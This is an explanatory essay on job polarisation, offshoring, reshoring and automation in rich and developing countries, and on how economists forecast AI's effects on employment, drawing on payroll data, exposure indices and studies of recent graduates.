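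Reijnders and de Vries (2018) separated the effect of offshoring from that of technology in rich and emerging economies. They found that technology raised the share of non-routine occupations in both groups. Offshoring added to the decline of routine jobs in the rich countries and partly offset it in the emerging ones. Das and Hilgenstock likewise found that greater involvement in international supply chains went with rising routine exposure in developing countries and falling exposure in rich ones.

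Vietnam's electronics factories are the clearest example of offshoring bringing routine work to a developing country. Gradín and colleagues suggest that offshoring may also explain why Bangladesh moved towards routine work in the 2000s, though they describe the evidence as weak.

Countries also compete for this work, so Mexico could lose assembly jobs to China without any automation. Maloney and Molina cite research by Hanson and Robertson (2008) on ten countries that export manufactures, including Mexico, Turkey and the Philippines. It found that competition from China had only slightly reduced demand for their exports.

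Offshoring explains less about countries that receive little offshored work. It helps explain the difference between Vietnam and the United States, but it hardly explains why Ghana has not polarised.

### Machines designed for other workforces

Companies design most new technology for customers in rich countries, where skilled workers are plentiful and routine workers are expensive. Suppose a software package lets one accountant do the work of five clerks. In a rich country, where an accountant earns $60,000 and a clerk $30,000, the package saves $90,000 a year. In a poor country with few accountants, an accountant might earn $20,000 and a clerk $3,000. The five clerks there cost $15,000, so a firm that replaced them would lose $5,000 a year even if the software were free.

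Acemoglu and Zilibotti developed this argument in *Productivity Differences* (2001). In their model, inventors in rich countries develop technologies that suit the skilled workers who are common there. Firms in poor countries can use the same technologies, but they produce less with them because less skilled workers have to do many of the tasks.

The argument differs from the one about low wages because cheaper machines would not solve the problem. The software becomes worth buying only when accountants become less scarce, clerks become more expensive or someone writes a package that a clerk can run. Such a package might make each clerk more productive and let a firm do without the accountant, rather than replace clerks.

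There is little evidence to distinguish between these explanations. Recent surveys cited by Martins-Neto and colleagues found that most firms in Brazil and Vietnam still do everyday tasks with pre-digital methods, but this could be because digital technology is too expensive, too difficult to run or badly suited to their workers.

### Could robots take the work back?

Automation in rich countries can also remove jobs in poor ones. Suppose the machine in the earlier example would cost a rich-country company $15,000 a year at home. The company instead sends the work of two people abroad for $11,000 a year, made up of $6,000 in wages and $5,000 in shipping. If the price of the machine then halves, its yearly cost falls to $9,000 and the company brings the work home because the machine is now cheaper.

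The two workers abroad lose their jobs to a machine that no employer in their own country would buy, because it costs more than their wages. The rich country gains few jobs, since the machine does the work. Economists call this return of production "reshoring".

Krenz and colleagues (2021) studied 43 countries and nine manufacturing sectors and found more reshoring where firms adopted more robots. Kinkel and colleagues (2015) surveyed 3,313 manufacturers in seven European countries and found that those using industrial robots were less likely to move production out of Europe. When a firm keeps production in Europe, poor countries lose jobs they would otherwise have gained, and counts of returning factories do not include these jobs.

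Research on the countries that might lose work has concentrated on Latin America and on robots in the United States.

| Study | Country | Exports to the United States | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faber (2020) | Mexico | – | Fell, especially among women and machine operators with little education |
| Artuc and colleagues (2019) | Mexico | Grew more slowly | No detectable effect |
| Kugler and colleagues (2020) | Colombia | – | Fell, especially among women, older and middle-aged workers and those in smaller firms |

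Artuc and colleagues estimated that one extra robot per thousand American workers reduced the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. They and Faber disagree about whether Mexicans lost jobs as a result. Both studies could be right about exports, because a factory that loses American orders may sell more at home, but they cannot both be right about total employment in the same places and years. The Colombian study also found that wages fell.

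These studies mostly cover the years before 2016 and countries that trade heavily with the United States. Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar (2019) found that automation had not yet reduced foreign investment in developing countries overall, so reshoring seems to have affected particular places without reversing offshoring in general.

Maloney and Molina worry more about countries that have not industrialised yet. Factories making clothes and simple electronics used to move from richer countries to poorer ones as wages rose, which economists call the flying geese pattern. If China replaces its assembly workers with robots instead of moving the work to poorer countries, countries in Africa may never get those jobs.

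### "Not yet" and "not by this route"

Low wages, small firms and scarce skills delay automation. If they are the main reason a country has not polarised, it should polarise once wages rise, machines get cheaper and more people can run them. The next countries to polarise would then probably be those with many routine jobs in the middle of the pay ranking and wages close to the level at which automation saves money. Indonesia and Mexico are plausible candidates, and Vietnam could follow if electronics companies automate assembly there.

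The change could also come quickly. Firms in the same industry pay similar wages and buy similar machines, so many of them may reach the break-even point within a few years of each other. Decades of stable employment in a routine occupation are therefore weak evidence that the jobs will last. The largest and highest-paying firms should automate first, so forecasters can watch them for early signs.

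A country that never builds up a large group of middle-paid routine jobs will not polarise through the automation of those jobs. In Ghana, 8 per cent of workers were in manufacturing in 2012/13. If machines replaced half of them, the country would lose 4 per cent of its jobs, too few to polarise employment nationally.

Such a country would not polarise, but automation could still harm it by preventing factory and office jobs from opening. People who leave farms would then continue to go into street trading and casual labour. Charts of past employment cannot show jobs that never existed, so researchers would have to compare the country with others that industrialised earlier, when those countries had the same level of income.

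A country can move from one case to the other. In the machine example, seven years of rising wages and falling machine prices make automation worthwhile in the poor country. But if the machine's price halves sooner, the rich-country company moves its work back home before then, and local employers may never create the routine jobs that the machine would have replaced.

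## Using the framework to predict the effects of AI

An economist who uses the task framework to forecast the effects of a new technology works through seven steps:

1. Decide which tasks the technology can do, or soon will.
2. Score each occupation by the share of its tasks on that list. This share is the occupation's exposure.
3. Find where the exposed occupations stand in the country's wage ranking.
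4. Compare the cost of the technology with the cost of the workers, task by task.
5. Estimate how much more customers will buy if the product gets cheaper.
6. Add any new tasks that the technology creates for people.
7. Work out which jobs displaced workers can move into, and whose pay they will hold down there.

The best-known forecasts stop after the second or third step because task descriptions are easier to find than figures on demand and mobility. But exposure alone does not even determine whether employment in an occupation will rise or fall.

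Suppose 1,000 lease reviewers check rental contracts for small businesses. Each contract takes four hours, and the reviewers' pay makes up 80 per cent of the price. AI then does half the work, so exposure is 50 per cent and a contract takes two hours. If the AI costs 5 per cent of the old price and firms pass on the saving, the price falls by 35 per cent.

| Extra sales for each 1% price cut | Reviewers employed | Reviewers employed if each contract also needs half an hour of checking |
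|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 620 | 722 |
| 1% | 769 | 833 |
| 2% | 1,183 | 1,111 |

Employment falls by 38 per cent in the first row and grows by 18 per cent in the third, although exposure is the same in both. Employment does not change when a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 1.6 per cent.

The last column adds a new task, checking the AI's work. This checking saves jobs where customers respond weakly to price but reduces jobs where they respond strongly, because it makes each review more expensive and so reduces the extra sales. The example holds pay constant, but in practice pay would change too, depending on which two hours of work the AI took over.

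### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often gone wrong at the first step, judging which tasks machines can do. In 2003, Autor and colleagues classed city driving and reading a scrawled cheque as non-routine, though machines could already do the second. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun and colleagues (1998) described a commercial system that had learned from examples of handwriting and read several million cheques a day. Driving took longer, but in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

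People still drive most taxis and lorries, so a prediction can be wrong about what machines can do without being wrong about employment. To replace a driver, a driverless car must also be cheaper, and regulators must allow it on the road.

Frey and Osborne made the most famous forecast of this kind in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine ratings of how much each occupation needed abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. They concluded that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70 per cent. They put the timescale at "perhaps" a decade or two.

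Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) replied in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of them did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues estimated the risk from the tasks that individual workers reported, and found that only 9 per cent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 rich countries.

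Thirteen years after Frey and Osborne published their estimate, far fewer than 47 per cent of American jobs have disappeared, and total employment has grown. They had estimated what was technically possible, but newspapers and governments read their figure as a forecast of job losses. They also published when the mix of American occupations was changing unusually slowly. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that it changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period since 1880.

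The lower estimate looks more accurate so far, but one of its assumptions is now out of date. Arntz and colleagues corrected Frey and Osborne's description of jobs but kept their view of what machines could do, so both forecasts treated creative work and dealing with people as barriers to automation. Frey and Osborne gave application software developers a 4 per cent risk of automation and retail sales staff 92 per cent. Retail sales jobs have declined, mainly because shoppers went online. But AI now writes software, and it talks to customers well enough that official forecasters expect it to take over more of the work of customer service staff.

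### American jobs after 2016

Polarisation has also stopped in the United States. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) report that employment in both low-paid and middle-paid occupations has declined while highly paid employment has grown. Growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled, and retail sales employment fell by 25 per cent in a decade. The share of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has risen by more than half since 2010, mostly through software and other computer work. In an interview with Harvard's news service (2025), Deming said the pace of change picked up in 2019.

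Middle-wage employment kept shrinking, as the routine hypothesis predicts, but low-wage employment stopped growing, so the chart of employment growth against pay is no longer U-shaped. This fits the account of the 1990s and 2000s only if something else had been adding low-wage jobs and then stopped, or if something new began to remove them.

American wage inequality fell after the pandemic began, which few people had predicted. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Dube and McGrew found that wages at the bottom grew fast enough to reverse about a quarter of the rise in inequality since 1980. Young workers without degrees gained most, especially those who changed employer. The economists attribute these gains to a tight labour market, in which employers had to compete for staff.

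Autor and Dorn explained the earlier growth in service jobs by rising demand, which should raise both pay and employment. Rising pay with stalled employment looks more like a shortage of people willing to do the work. A forecaster who extended the U-shaped chart by ten years in 2016 would have been wrong about employment in the lowest-paid jobs and would have had no reason to expect their pay to rise.

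### Machines that learn from examples

When programmers had to write down every rule, "routine" and "automatable" described nearly the same tasks. As Polanyi observed, people know more than they can tell, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. It does need many examples in digital form, and it improves fastest where someone can quickly check whether an answer is right.

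Writing software meets both conditions, since programmers have published enormous amounts of code and a test shows whether a program works. Cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen meets neither condition well. Some routine tasks don't meet them either. A workshop may file its paper invoices by a simple rule, but an AI system cannot file them if nobody scans them.

An occupation's routine task intensity is a poor guide to how much of its work AI can do. The index ranks developers, lawyers and analysts among the least routine workers, but much of what they produce is text or code that a language model can also produce.

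AI can now complete many freelance projects from beginning to end. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Each project combines several tasks, so this result weakens the argument that people keep their jobs because machines can do only parts of them. However, the index includes only projects that a freelancer can deliver as files, which excludes most work with patients, pupils or physical objects.

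Economists have therefore built new measures of exposure. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. Tasks count fully if the model alone could do this, and half if it would need additional software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of the first kind and four of the second, scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Another measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, tracks what people actually ask the AI model Claude to do. It separates requests that hand a task over to the model from those in which the person and the model work together.

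These measures go out of date quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) draw on five sources. Those that estimate what AI could do are based on its abilities in mid-2023 or earlier. Measures of actual use may describe early adopters. The Bureau warns that its categories only rank occupations against one another and do not forecast adoption or job losses. It also notes that all five treat an occupation's tasks as independent, so they leave out bottlenecks, such as a signature that only a qualified person may give.

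The Bureau's forecasts go beyond measuring exposure but are deliberately cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau says it assumes technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. According to the trade publication TechInformed, it projects that computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and data scientists by 35 per cent, compared with nearly 4 per cent for all occupations. The Bureau therefore expects some of the most exposed occupations to grow faster than average. Its assumption about the pace of technology is hard to defend for AI, whose score on freelance work rose sixteenfold in 13 months, but its forecasts also allow for rising demand, which exposure scores do not.

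### Competing predictions

Many researchers expect AI to affect highly paid office work first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2020) compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks. By this measure, robots were most relevant to low-paid occupations, software to middle-paid ones and AI to highly paid ones. Webb concluded that if AI replaced labour as earlier technologies had, it would narrow the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay. The three-skill model also suggests a narrower gap, because automating the most complex tasks lowers high-skill workers' relative pay most.

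Company leaders have made stronger predictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Fairlie and Wu, 2026, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*). Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said that he had expected more displacement by now.

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor made the more hopeful suggestion that AI could let people with moderate training do work now reserved for highly paid experts. Nurse practitioners show what this might look like, since they diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs, which American law once left to doctors. With AI to support their judgement, more people could take on such tasks, which would raise demand for middle-skill workers and lower the price of expert services. Autor argued that employers and governments could choose to bring this about,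 but did not claim that it would happen by itself.

The best early evidence for Autor's view comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied about 5,000 customer support agents at one company who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by about a third, while the most experienced gained almost nothing, because the assistant in effect passed on the best agents' methods. But if customers do not raise more problems, a team that works 14 per cent faster needs 12 per cent fewer people, so a tool that helps novices may still lead a company to hire fewer of them.

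Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effects of automation on an occupation depend on which tasks remain, because workers must be able to do all of them. If a machine takes the simple tasks, only people with the expertise for the difficult ones can do the job, so employment falls and pay rises. If it takes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

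| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with problems that need training to solve. In stockrooms, it took over pricing and record-keeping, which had been the expert part of the job, and left workers with counting and shelving. A measure of exposure would have put the two occupations in the same category. The argument also offers a better explanation for the rise in clerks' pay, which had puzzled Autor and Dorn.

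To test it more widely, Autor and Thompson identified the tasks that 303 occupations lost and gained between 1977 and 2018. They treated a task as expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. In occupations that lost their less expert tasks, pay rose and employment fall relative to the average, while the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that gained tasks also gaining workers.

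The example of the two clerks is less conclusive than the wider test, because online shopping created warehouse jobs regardless of how software changed the work. The model also assumes that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks could have fallen simply because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping.

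Under their argument, AI's effect on lease reviewers' pay depends on which tasks it takes over. If AI reads the contracts and leaves the reviewers to negotiate with landlords' lawyers, fewer people can do the job, so pay should rise. Pay should fall if AI makes the legal judgements and the reviewers only collect documents from clients, because almost anyone can do that. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) extend the argument to more powerful AI, including a scenario in which human labour becomes obsolete. They think it is very difficult to know which occupations will do well. The argument is useful only if people still have some tasks left and forecasters know which ones.

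### Fewer young people hired

The most detailed evidence on employment so far comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month up to June 2026, all at firms that had used ADP since January 2021. They sorted occupations into fifths by the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues.

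They found no widespread job losses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed group of young workers is therefore about 19 per cent smaller than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as the rest (89 is 19 per cent less than 110). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

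Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more. Counting redundancies would therefore miss most of the change, as it would have during the earlier decline of routine jobs. Base pay hardly differed by exposure to AI, though the records exclude bonuses and shares. Either pay is slow to adjust, or the opposing effects in Autor and Thompson's model have cancelled out.

The effect of AI on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of such use. Where they mostly work with it, employment did not fall, and it grew slightly for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind that people learn from textbooks, and complements what they learn on the job. This would explain why experience protects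 workers, but their measure of codified knowledge overlaps so much with education that they cannot separate the two.

The next table shows the change in employment, in percentage points, in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records since 2018. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Adjusted for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
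| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −4.8 (3.3) | +3.1 (3.2) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −6.2 (3.4) | +2.5 (3.0) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −6.6 (3.8) | +2.1 (4.0) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −4.5 (5.1) | 0.0 (4.0) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −4.4 (5.2) | +0.8 (4.3) |

Rising interest rates do not explain the gap among the youngest workers. Adjusting for education halves it, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. Whether to adjust for education depends on why recent graduates are doing worse. If the pandemic disrupted their learning and made them less employable, the adjusted gap is closer to the effect of AI. If they are doing worse because AI does what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

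Critics have two further objections, the first of which is about timing. Frank and colleagues found that the position of exposed jobs was already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to other occupations up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The reversal of the pandemic boom explains only the first 13 points of that fall, because the other 17 or so came after exposed jobs had returned to their usual position.

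The other objection is that the sample contains too many large firms and too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in a large government survey, a fall within the margin of error. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between exposure and falling employment, but the payroll data do not confirm this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

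France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reports that they went into retail and food service. These graduates have moved down the wage ranking from near the top, whereas in the usual account of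 polarisation clerks move down from the middle.

Such moves may help explain why unemployment has risen so little. Fairlie and Wu examined graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when most of them look for their first job. Their unemployment had not risen significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently. These figures count a graduate who serves coffee as employed, so they rule out a surge in unemployment but not a decline in the quality of first jobs.

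The total number of office jobs is harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But extending a 14-year trend through a pandemic is a weak way to estimate what would have happened without AI, and the report mentions interest rates and the end of a hiring boom as other possible causes.

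Economists still disagree about the cause. Tucker Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026) that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear sign of an effect on employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings could both be true, because a change confined to people in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of workers in the ADP data, would barely affect national totals.

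Not all exposed occupations are declining. Nicole Smith of the Pew Research Center reports in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) that men's employment in the most exposed occupations has grown faster than women's, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree. Women hold most clerical jobs, so part of the difference could come from AI continuing to replace routine clerical work, as earlier software did.

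### Exposure in developing countries

Fewer jobs are exposed to AI in poorer countries because fewer people there work in offices. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024) divides exposed jobs into those where AI would probably assist workers and those where it could more easily replace them. Judges are in the first group, because society is unlikely to let a machine pass sentence, and telemarketers are in the second.

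| Share of employment | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, AI more likely to assist | 27% | 16% | 8% |
| Exposed, AI more likely to replace | 33% | 24% | 18% |
| **All exposed jobs** | **60%** | **40%** | **26%** |

*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2023), an International Labour Organization study, used a stricter definition and got much lower figures. It estimated that AI could automate most tasks in 5.5 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4 per cent in low-income ones. The shares of jobs that AI could improve were closer together, at 13.4 and 10.4 per cent. Clerical work was by far the most exposed.

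Both sets of figures are based on the assumption that an occupation involves similar tasks everywhere, although managers and professionals in poorer countries do less analytic work. A manager who rarely writes reports has less work that a language model could take over or help with.

Poor internet access limits the benefits further. In *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), a World Bank and International Labour Organization study, Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta used household surveys from Latin America to estimate that 26 to 38 per cent of jobs were exposed to generative AI. It could fully automate 2 to 5 per cent of all jobs and make workers more productive in 8 to 14 per cent. But in about 17 million jobs, nearly half of those that stood to gain, workers lacked the digital access they would need.

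A poor internet connection denies workers a useful tool but also protects them from replacement, though this protection is uneven. The jobs most at risk were in finance, insurance and public administration, and exposure was highest among people with formal, urban, better-paid jobs, who are the most likely to be online already. In a poor country, AI could therefore remove some of the few good jobs without producing the U-shaped pattern of job polarisation.

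Low wages may also protect workers less from AI than from earlier machines, because a firm can rent AI by the month instead of buying expensive equipment. Suppose AI costs $240 a year per clerk and saves each clerk a tenth of their time. A firm with ten clerks, each paid $3,000 a year, could then manage with nine, saving $3,000 in wages for $2,400 in AI fees. The firm needs no technician to install the AI, but it needs reliable electricity and digital records, which many small firms lack.

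Outsourced office work faces the most immediate risk. The Philippines employs well over a million people in call centres and back offices that serve foreign companies, and most of the support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study worked there. These workers already have fast connections and digital records, so the obstacles that slow AI elsewhere do not protect them. Low local wages offer little protection either, because the client compares the price of the service with the price of AI.

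Suppose a Manila call centre charges an American retailer $12 an hour for an agent who helps six customers in that time, or $2 a customer. If an AI system can answer the simpler half of the questions for 50 cents each, the retailer saves money by using it, even though the agent earns a small fraction of an American wage. The remaining agents will handle the harder questions, and Autor and Thompson's argument implies that they should earn more. But new agents learn the job by answering simple questions, and a country without an outsourcing industry would win its first contracts by taking on the same work.
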